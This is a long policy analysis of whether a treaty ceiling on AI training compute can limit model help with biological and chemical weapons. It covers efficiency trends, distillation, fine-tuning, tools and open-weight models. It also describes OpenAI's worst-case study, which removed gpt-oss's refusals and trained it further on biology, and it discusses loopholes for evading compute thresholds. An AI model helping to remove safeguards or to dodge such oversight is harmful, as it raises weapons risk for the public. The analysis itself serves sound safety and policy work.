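The evidence on whether Claude Opus 4 helps novices is mixed. It was among the models tested in the trial that found no clear benefit, but the trial does not prove Anthropic wrong, because its interval includes a gain of up to 2.6-fold. States that accept doubt as a sufficient reason for a limit would therefore set the ceiling below Claude Opus 4, even though the best available experiment found little effect.

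The ceiling is much higher if the test is whether AI can replace rare experts. A cautious government might still set it near the present frontier, because Anthropic was less sure about Claude Mythos 5 than about earlier models, but a government that trusted the developers' judgement would have no reason to stop training there.

The argument for a lower ceiling is that trained people will become dangerous first, because they need less help. Suppose there are 1 million trained biologists and 100 million educated novices, and one person in 10 million from each group attempts an attack each year. Novices would then make ten attempts a year, and biologists one every ten years. If an early model raised a biologist's chance of success from 5% to 10%, and a novice's from 0.01% to 0.05%, it would cause one extra successful attack by a biologist every 200 years and one by a novice every 250 years.

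If a later model raised a novice's chance of success to 0.5%, novices would carry out about one more successful attack every 20 years. In this example, most of the danger comes from trained people when models are weak and from novices when models are strong. If governments waited for evidence that models help novices before setting a ceiling, they would be too late to prevent the earlier danger from trained people.

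Taken literally, this argument leads to a very low ceiling. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to skilled attackers, in the sense of making them generally more productive. If the small gain that OpenAI measured for biologists were real, the ceiling would have to be below even GPT-4's training compute, which Epoch AI estimates, with great uncertainty, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Any model that is useful to biologists would probably give this kind of help, so the ceiling would in effect ban good research assistants.

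A ceiling would also do little about the most skilled people. The specialists in Anthropic's second trial could already plan a largely feasible attack, and a ceiling can't remove that knowledge. Trained people are also easier to check than novices, because they are fewer and many work for universities or companies that can vet them. These points favour basing the ceiling on how much models help people between the two extremes, such as biology graduates who lack the specific skills a weapon requires. They have enough training to use good advice, and they far outnumber specialists.

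No published laboratory trial has tested how much AI helps experts. METR urges researchers to start developing such trials now, but warns that they will be harder to run because expert teams are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. Money is less of an obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR estimates for one well-known set of biology questions. But the trial required more than a year of work by a team of four.

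That delay is a particular problem for a ceiling. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if the results are bad. This works for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but METR accepts that it does not work for an irreversible release. A ceiling has to apply before training starts, so negotiators would have to extrapolate from trials of older, weaker models. Even for the Active Site trial, forecasters predicted that 27% of people with a model would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did.

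## How fast the compute needed for weapons uplift is falling

The compute needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling, so a fixed ceiling becomes less effective over time. Central estimates of the decline range from about threefold to tenfold a year, with very wide margins of error, and nobody has measured the rate for the ability to help with weapons. If that ability follows the general trend, a ceiling set at a tenth of the compute used to train the first dangerous model would prevent the training of similar models for only one to two years. After that, states would have to lower the ceiling or slow the research that reduces the compute needed.

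### The arithmetic of a falling requirement

Algorithmic progress includes better model designs, better training methods and better data. If it makes training *r* times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a fixed ability after *t* years is

C(t) = C0 / r^t

where C0 is the compute that the ability needed at first. The time until a smaller amount of compute, C, is enough is therefore log(C0 / C) divided by log(r).

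Take an ability that first needs 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how many years pass before smaller training runs can produce it.

| Yearly gain (r) | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 | Years until 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the final run would cost $70 million at first, then $700,000 at 10^24 and $70,000 at 10^23. Cheaper chips would lower these costs further.

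### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which measured how much less compute developers needed over time to train models that predict text equally well. Its uncertainty range runs from a halving every 2 months to a halving every 22 months, or from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold gain per year. In the period it covers, growth in compute improved performance more than better algorithms did. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it leaves out post-training, where developers have since made some of their largest gains.

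*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the sixfold rate by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. To measure how much extra compute raises capability, the paper compares models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used the same methods and data throughout each family. Capability rose by 0.168 for each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in compute, and by 0.297 a year when compute was held constant. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

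The 0.168 figure is the weak point because it is based on 12 models from three families. Analyzed separately, two of the families imply gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50 for the yearly gain.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Its author guesses that, with post-training included, the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. That is a wide range for a treaty, since a tenfold margin would last more than three years at the low end and about seven months at the high end.

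All of these rates describe general ability. The benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used lean towards mathematics and reasoning, on which developers have spent heavily, and the rate for biology or chemistry could be quite different. It might be slower if practical laboratory knowledge depends on rare documents that no training method can replace, or faster for someone who trained a model on biological data. The starting point is just as uncertain, since nobody knows the smallest amount of compute that first gave serious help with a weapon. The formula therefore shows how quickly a ceiling could weaken, but not when a particular ceiling would fail.

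It also assumes that whoever trains the model knows the best methods. Epoch AI suggests that soon after frontier models can help novices make biological weapons, novices may have enough compute to train such models themselves. "Soon" may be too strong, because even if the cost of the run falls sixfold a year, it will take almost four years to reach $70,000. A novice would also still need the data and the techniques, many of which companies keep secret. A well-funded group with a few good engineers would be able to train such a model earlier.

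### The disclosures of late 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company uses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He credited better algorithms with much of the recent gain in ability. He expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little.

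According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figures include post-training, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by excluding it.

Anthropic hasn't said which of its models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that several Opus models were, possibly including Claude Opus 5, and that the stronger Mythos and Fable models used more. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as CB-1, meaning it could not rule out that the model would help novices make known weapons. If Nesov is right about Opus 5, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed it. This is an outsider's guess, but it is a reason to doubt that such a ceiling would do much to prevent AI help with weapons.

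California enacted SB 53, a law on the safety of large developers' models, in September 2025. When Anthropic, one of the companies it covers, supported the bill, it described a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold ten times lower, 10^25, because the higher one could miss capable models. The change within a year shows how quickly such thresholds become outdated. McCandlish thinks it might affect Anthropic more than most developers, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The proposal is for oversight, not a ban, so developers could still train above 10^25.

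In November, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when its methods improve, and the text in question was OpenAI's own code, not biology, so the result does not show that *r* is now seven times higher. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, gives a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. That would make the jump a one-off. Anthropic's loss curve also ends with a sharp drop, for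 an unreleased model of November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The change may therefore not be limited to OpenAI, though one model is weak evidence.

General capability scores have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has tentatively suggested that models differ in how well they use a longer output, which could explain the mismatch. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90% acceleration in those scores to April 2024, around the rise of models that reason before answering. A rate of around sixfold is still a fair working assumption for now, but there is no good reason to expect *r* to stay constant for the life of a treaty.

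### What happens to a fixed ceiling

Suppose states adopt a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP because they think anything trained with more, using the methods then available, would be too dangerous. To keep the same abilities out of reach, they would have to divide the ceiling by *r* every year. If *r* is 3, the ceiling would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years and 1.2 × 10^23 after four. If *r* is 6, it would fall to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP after two years and 7.7 × 10^21 after four.

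The last figure is below the 10^22 at which MIRI's draft would begin oversight. The largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100 chips, could complete a run of that size in a week or two. So a rule that at first applied to a few large developers would come to cover ordinary companies and university departments, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters.

If states left the ceiling unchanged, models trained under it would keep getting more capable. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that models would still have gained about 0.3 units a year if training compute had been held constant. A ceiling set at the compute of the best models would therefore have prevented a little under half of the progress.

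According to backslashN, Anthropic's disclosure is "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored computers may soon be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He guesses that training Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that 2026 methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP. That is far more than a small hidden cluster could supply. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, though, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in another 2.6 years.

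### Slowing the research

A treaty could try to reduce *r* itself through a research ban, as Scher and colleagues propose. They would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If a ban cut the yearly gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold, the compute requirement would take 5.7 years to fall tenfold, rather than 1.3.

It is less clear what the ban would have to cover. Epoch AI argues that most of the gain has probably come from better data rather than better algorithms. Companies improve their data by cleaning text, choosing a good mix of sources and writing practice problems, and a bank or a hospital might do much of the same work for its own model. A ban limited to new model designs would miss this work, but extending it to cover data would also make it apply to firms with no interest in frontier AI.

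A ceiling without a research ban might even push *r* up. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that if pre-training were limited, companies could use the time to find better ways to train. Anthropic has an interest in avoiding tight limits, but a company that can't gain more capability by adding chips will put its researchers to work on efficiency.

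Some people would instead publish advances in training methods. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, which is based on the idea that openness is safe as long as inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use the advances. This approach fails once a small cluster is enough to train a model that provides weapons uplift, and the published methods would help make that happen sooner.

The research ban is also hard to justify by the risk of biological and chemical weapons alone, because the improvements it would block also reduce the compute needed to train every other kind of model, including models for medicine and for detecting epidemics. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback because they are trying to prevent human extinction. A government worried only about these weapons might prefer to restrict work on making biological models more efficient, but that rule would not cover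 general improvements that also apply to biological models.

### Improvements that need large training runs

The formula may exaggerate how quickly small runs become dangerous, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested the transformer, the design behind today's language models, against an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When developers measure progress while their training runs are growing, they credit better methods with some gains that come from scale.

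Under a ceiling, training runs could not grow, so this part of the gain would disappear. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates a similar case with invented numbers. A company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods, a gain of about 3.3-fold. At last year's scale of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods would have matched only what the old methods could do with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson is writing about AI that improves itself, not about treaties, but that scenario also holds compute roughly constant. He thinks the correction is probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time.

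The correction could matter more for a ceiling that keeps falling, because each cut moves training further below the scale at which the newest methods work best. The experimental study implies a yearly gain of only 2.23-fold at 10^23 FLOP. Suppose the requirement for some ability falls sixfold a year from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP and 2.23-fold a year after that. It would reach 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years, instead of the 2.6 years it would take if it fell sixfold a year throughout.

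But the evidence for the slower rate is weak. The researchers ran their experiments at or below 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. They also did not account for post-training. Better data may also help at any scale. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most improvements need larger runs.

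Some of the measured gain comes from distillation. If everyone obeyed a compute ceiling, developers would have no new, stronger models to distill from, but they could still use old ones.

### Buying time

A ceiling on training compute can be worth having even if it only delays a dangerous ability. Based on figures from Ho and colleagues, if frontier training compute stopped growing, an ability that was one year away would take about 1.9 years to arrive, and one that was three years away would take about 5.6. If governments use the extra time to strengthen defences such as DNA screening and vaccine production, the ability will do less harm when it arrives.

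The size of the delay is very uncertain, because the estimate of 0.3 units a year at fixed compute has a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.1, an ability that would otherwise arrive in a year would take 5.5 years, which is long enough to build real defences. At 0.5, it would take about 13 months, so the ceiling would delay it by only about a month.

Delay could matter a good deal for CB-2, the threshold at which a model can replace rare experts on novel weapons. In September 2026, developers judged that their models had not reached it. Delay would be less useful against known weapons, because a ceiling at the frontier would arrive after the models that Anthropic and OpenAI already treat as able to help novices. In either case, delay helps only if someone uses the time to build defences. Promoting a treaty as protection against biological weapons could make legislators less willing to fund other protection.

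### Limiting loss instead of compute

States could avoid repeatedly cutting the compute limit by limiting a measure that tracks ability more closely. When OpenAI published its loss figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measures. Companies would not cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in response.

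A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because it still holds when training becomes more efficient. A developer that learns to train twice as efficiently reaches the loss limit with half the compute but doesn't get past it. For this reason, one commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

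But loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. A limit on loss would permit both models, and o3 is the one that beat most experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and the omission of reinforcement learning is a serious one for weapons risk.

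A limit on loss would also be harder to verify than a limit on compute. Inspectors can estimate compute without seeing the model, but to check a loss figure they would have to run the model on text that its developer had never seen, and rival states would have to agree on that text. Pachocki's proposal avoids this problem because it is for companies that adopt limits individually, but states that distrust each other could not avoid it.

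### Changing the limit by treaty

If states keep a compute ceiling, the treaty needs a way to change it. Finke, who has studied this most closely, concentrates on raising the limit. He proposes an initial period of five years. The parties would have to accept the new organisation's conditions for relaxing the limit. Those conditions must address catastrophic misuse as well as rogue AI and damage to society. If the parties can't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke would judge possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the risk, whether states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties used something similar.

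The parties could reasonably take five years to decide when to loosen the treaty, but algorithmic progress would require them to tighten it at least once a year. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency compounds to 243-fold and a sixfold gain to almost 7,800-fold. If those rates held, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP left unchanged throughout Finke's first period would by its end allow abilities that had needed at least 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP at the start.

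Older treaties show that this is possible but slow. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on the chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that binds them all. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can amend its lists of controlled chemicals without renegotiating the treaty. The first additions to those lists, made after nerve-agent poisonings in England in 2018, came into force about 20 months after the first proposal. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about sixfold at the lower rate and twentyfold at the higher one.

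Who sets the thresholds can affect both how quickly they change and how many states consent to them. Scher and colleagues would allow changes after the treaty takes effect, made by an Executive Council that at first includes only the United States and China. They argue that a small group can respond faster. But two members can also deadlock, and other states would be bound by limits they had no vote on. Finke wants the parties to agree jointly on the conditions, though he would accept a decision by a designated subset of them if unanimity proves too difficult. Miotti and Wasil propose an annual review meeting, which would give more states a say but, to work, would have to set each year's ceiling low enough to allow for the progress expected before the next meeting.

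A treaty could instead make the cuts automatic. The ceiling might fall threefold every January unless the members voted to keep it, so a deadlock would not stop the cuts. The right rate would be hard to choose. If the compute needed for a given ability actually fell sixfold a year, a ceiling that fell threefold would still let the permitted abilities grow as if compute were doubling every year. The same ceiling would ban more and more harmless models if the compute needed fell only twofold.

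Developers know their own rates of progress best, but a company that wanted a higher ceiling would have a reason to understate them. Anthropic's disclosure shows how far off outsiders' estimates can be. The body that sets the limit would therefore need declared compute figures for many models and their results on a fixed set of biological and chemical tests. It could then estimate the smallest training run that produces a worrying score and set the ceiling below it. Finke suggests that states might restrict particular abilities directly instead of using compute as a proxy, but he considers a compute limit easier to verify.

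Each cut to the ceiling would also give members a reason to leave. Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. He intends this for cases where a state outside the treaty suddenly catches up. But a member that thought the latest cut favoured its rival could try to use the same clause, and its developers would keep every efficiency improvement they had made under the ceiling.

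## Whether models trained below the ceiling can be made capable afterwards

People can make a finished model considerably more capable without repeating its original training. They can train it further, teach it with a stronger model's answers, give it search tools or let it work longer on each question. These methods raise test scores, often with a small fraction of the original compute. There is much less evidence that they increase the help a model gives with biological or chemical weapons. When OpenAI tried to maximise the biological abilities of its open-weight model gpt-oss, the resulting model was about as capable as o3, which the company already sold.

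### Further training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures improvements made after training by their "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to raise a model's score by the same amount. Most of the methods it reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

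With post-training, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 5 × 10^24 or more on some tests. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, a fivefold gain equals about 11 months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 20 months. Some estimates of progress already include post-training, so adding these gains to them would count post-training twice. The gains are also narrow. Teaching a model to use a calculator improves its arithmetic, whereas more training compute tends to improve most of its abilities. The figures come from models from 2023 and earlier.

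More recent models show larger and broader gains from reinforcement learning, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 suggests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives further figures that Kaplan published in December. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, yet scored 12 points lower. These figures don't show how much compute the reinforcement learning took, so the gains may have required a lot of it.

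They do show that a ceiling should count post-training. Heim and Koessler reasonably left it out in 2024, when it added about 1% to total training compute. But a developer that had reached a ceiling on pre-training alone could now use its remaining chips for reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects a limit on pre-training loss to cause the same shift, and thinks this could make development more dangerous.

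### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant biological data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss-120B that no longer refused dangerous requests, and trained it further on biology problems with access to a web browser.

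They measured its ability with four sets of questions. Three covered, respectively, errors in published laboratory procedures, errors in unpublished ones, and hands-on knowledge. The fourth required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. SecureBio ran four more tests.

The altered model scored substantially higher than the released model on many of the tests, mostly because it had stopped refusing and had become better at using the browser. On the written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to respond, while the altered model scored above the experts' score of about 20%. The alteration made the model more dangerous, but much of the added danger came from giving users access to knowledge the model already had.

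The altered model beat o3 by one point on hands-on knowledge and did worse on the other three sets. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in published procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. Taking the most common answer from several copies didn't help either. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached High, the threshold for meaningful help to novices.

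This is good evidence that a well-funded attacker could not have made gpt-oss much more capable with the methods of mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about models in general. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so the easiest gains were gone, and a model with less of this training might improve much more. Wallace and colleagues also caution that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, and they did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

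The starting point also matters, because a small improvement is enough to take a model over a threshold if the model starts just below it. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if AI keeps improving at a similar pace.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a stronger teacher. A good teacher can supply correct answers with the reasoning written out, so the student needs less training to learn a skill than it would from ordinary internet text, which contains many errors and seldom shows its writers' reasoning. The teacher's developer has already done the large training run that made those answers possible. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, training a small model on a larger one's explanations gave a gain of about tenfold using 2.5% of the original compute.

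Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that competitors can also distill those models to acquire abilities in a fraction of the usual time and at a fraction of the cost, and that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory accusing six Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale, which it says made their development faster and cheaper. But the abilities it lists for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba include coding, mathematics and customer service, not biology or chemistry, so it doesn't show that their models gained weapons knowledge from the American ones.

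A ceiling needs a rule for how much of the teacher's compute to count. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a technical study of how well students learn, sets out the options, which amount to this formula:

total compute = student's training + *a* × teacher's answering + *b* × teacher's training

Here *a* and *b* are each 1 if the item counts and 0 if it doesn't. A company that already owns a teacher can sensibly set *b* to 0 when it plans its budget, because it has already spent the money. Setting *b* to 0 makes less sense for a ceiling, which is meant to limit what the student can do, because the teacher's training contributed to that no matter who paid for it.

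Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count the teacher's compute. They call leaving it out the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the compute for DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers. They credited the European Commission's draft guidance with counting teachers' compute. The final version, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), in effect sets *a* to 1 for private training data and *b* to 0.

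New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, at first covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. The state removed that provision in 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer that trains a teacher model above a threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model distilled from it below the threshold. A ceiling deals with this better than a reporting rule does, because training the teacher would itself be illegal, and the scheme would work only if inspectors missed that training. Existing teachers are a harder problem, because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using them and defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's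 parameters. On a plain reading, the compute used to train the teacher and generate its answers would not count towards a new student's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's technical body could still stop distillation runs above 10^22 FLOP, because it would keep a list of the methods permitted for runs of that size.

A distilled model usually doesn't surpass the model it learned from by much, so distilling old models mainly spreads existing abilities. That is a serious problem if the aim is to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, since Anthropic and OpenAI already treat their best models as able to give such help. It matters less for novel weapons, because both companies judged in September 2026 that none of their models could replace the rare experts needed.

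### How the counting rule changes the result

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and then fine-tunes it with 1% of that, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Together the two runs use 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP. The last row of the table adds a teacher model trained with 10^26 FLOP before the ceiling took effect.

| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Ceiling of 10^25 | Ceiling of 5 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
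| Each run separately | 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^22 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Both runs together | 5.05 × 10^24 | Allowed | Fine-tuning banned |
| Both runs and the teacher | About 1.05 × 10^26 | Banned | Banned |

Adding the fine-tuning compute to the base model's total makes little difference unless the base model is already very close to the ceiling. Under a ceiling of 10^25, the developer could fine-tune the same model 100 times before reaching the limit, even though the first run might make the model dangerous. Counting the teacher model's compute, by contrast, raises the total more than twentyfold.

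If training runs are counted separately, a developer could split one large run into many small ones. EU guidance guards against this by including the compute behind any existing parameters that a new model builds on. But someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, that is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 33 times the size of the fine-tuning run. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold is meant to spare most people who adapt models from these duties. That is reasonable for paperwork, but the threshold would not catch a small run that taught a model about weapons.

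Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that anyone can get free from the compute count, partly because records of them are often poor and partly because everyone already has the abilities they provide. To prevent abuse, they suggest still counting anything that the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. They leave open what to do when someone further trains an open-weight model that is already over the threshold, which would be one of the most common cases under a ceiling. Counting the original model's compute in full would forbid even a hospital from making a small adjustment to it, while exempting it entirely would let anyone start with a model above the ceiling.

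### Search, tools and longer reasoning

A model can also do better without changing its parameters. Retrieval gives it documents to read as it answers, so it can use facts it didn't learn in training. Other software can do calculations or run code for it. It can also write out its reasoning, check its work and try again, which takes more computation per answer but no training. In a review by Davidson and colleagues, prompting a model to reason step by step improved results on many tests as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold would.

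Some models need a little fine-tuning to use tools well. Teaching one early model to browse the web took about 0.01% of its original training compute and produced a more than thirteenfold gain on a question-answering test. The benefit depends heavily on the task. A method that retrieves similar passages produced a more than 43-fold gain on one text-prediction test, but smaller gains on others.

*More compute, more capability*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026, reports that letting recent models use up to 10 million tokens per task, rather than 1 million, improved their software engineering results by about 25%. Allowing up to 5 million tokens improved results on mathematical and academic questions by about 22%. The models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks.

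The institute also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from a larger token budget than older ones.

This computation is tiny compared with training. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens. That is a millionth of 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of the level at which monitoring of training would begin under the draft by Scher and colleagues. A ceiling on training compute wouldn't affect it. A separate limit on the compute used when running models would be very hard to enforce for open-weight models, since a long task from one user looks much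 like a lot of short tasks from different users.

The gains from extra computation may be smaller for weapons, though. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and little where feedback is weak. Laboratory biology is closer to the second case, because properly checking a procedure requires an experiment that may take days. Taking a vote among repeated answers didn't help gpt-oss, which fits this explanation, although voting is a crude way to use more computation. AISI's results also don't cover biological or chemical weapons.

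### A separate limit on post-training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on each run of further training on a model that predates the agreement. A run at this limit would cost about $100,000, based on the price MIRI gives for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

The limit of 10^23 FLOP could block a large reinforcement learning run like the one that may account for the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but it would restrict ordinary fine-tuning much less. For gpt-oss-120B, the limit is about 2% of the original training compute, which is more than fine-tuning typically needs. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it is 0.1%. The limit is therefore stricter for the largest models, but it still permits some of the low-compute methods that Davidson and colleagues describe.

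Monitoring is a better protection than the limit itself. The draft would require approval for the fine-tuning run in the example, which uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could refuse it if its data included dangerous biology. They would not check runs below 10^22 FLOP. A run just under that threshold would use about 0.2% of the compute used for gpt-oss-120B, which is enough for some useful fine-tuning, and the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored could finish it in about a week. The same cluster could reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days if its owner broke the rules.

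Lowering both levels would catch more of these runs, but it would also cover ordinary work by universities and small companies. The draft would also need another rule, because a limit on each run lets someone do several in succession, each just below it. MIRI acknowledges that the effects of post-training and of compute used when a model is run are very uncertain. The limit is sensible for slowing progress toward superintelligence, which would presumably take large improvements. But a model might need only a small improvement to help with weapons, in which case the data used matters more than the number of operations.

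### The missing measurements

Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the gain from these methods is specific to weapons. Davidson and colleagues relied on general tests, and the institute's largest gains were in computing and mathematics. The gpt-oss study comes closest, because it also reports results for a version that no longer refused requests but had no further biological training. But most of its questions were harmless stand-ins for weapons work, and Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to compliance and browsing.

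It is also unclear whether these gains in capability help the people who use the models. The gpt-oss study included no novices, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that capable models don't necessarily make novices more successful. Researchers could test this by giving one group a model trained below a proposed ceiling, a second group the same model after further training, and a third group the further-trained model with better tools and a larger reasoning budget. With the group sizes that current guidance implies, the trial would need about 500 to 900 people.

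Without those results, negotiators could set the ceiling lower to allow for later improvement. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar "safety buffer" for deployed models, with protections that start before a model reaches a dangerous level. If an unimproved model became dangerous at 10^25 FLOP, a ceiling of 2 × 10^24 would allow for a fivefold gain, and one of 5 × 10^23 for a twentyfold gain. The buffer could be smaller if the tests that identified the danger already used the best available fine-tuning and tools, because it would only need to cover methods that people invent later.

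## What a ceiling adds when capable open-weight models are already public

A ceiling on training can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. They had passed Claude Opus 4 in general ability, and that was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out serious help to novices in making weapons. A ceiling could still prevent the extra help that stronger models would give. The benefit depends on how much the public models already help, which nobody has measured well.

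### Marginal uplift as a test

A ceiling's benefit should be measured only by the marginal uplift it prevents, meaning the help a new model would give beyond search engines, textbooks and the best downloadable model.

The test comes from a dispute about publishing models, not about training them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, objected that many warnings about open-weight models left out the comparison. An open-weight model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, for example, but so could the internet. They proposed that anyone assessing such a risk should take six steps:

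1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
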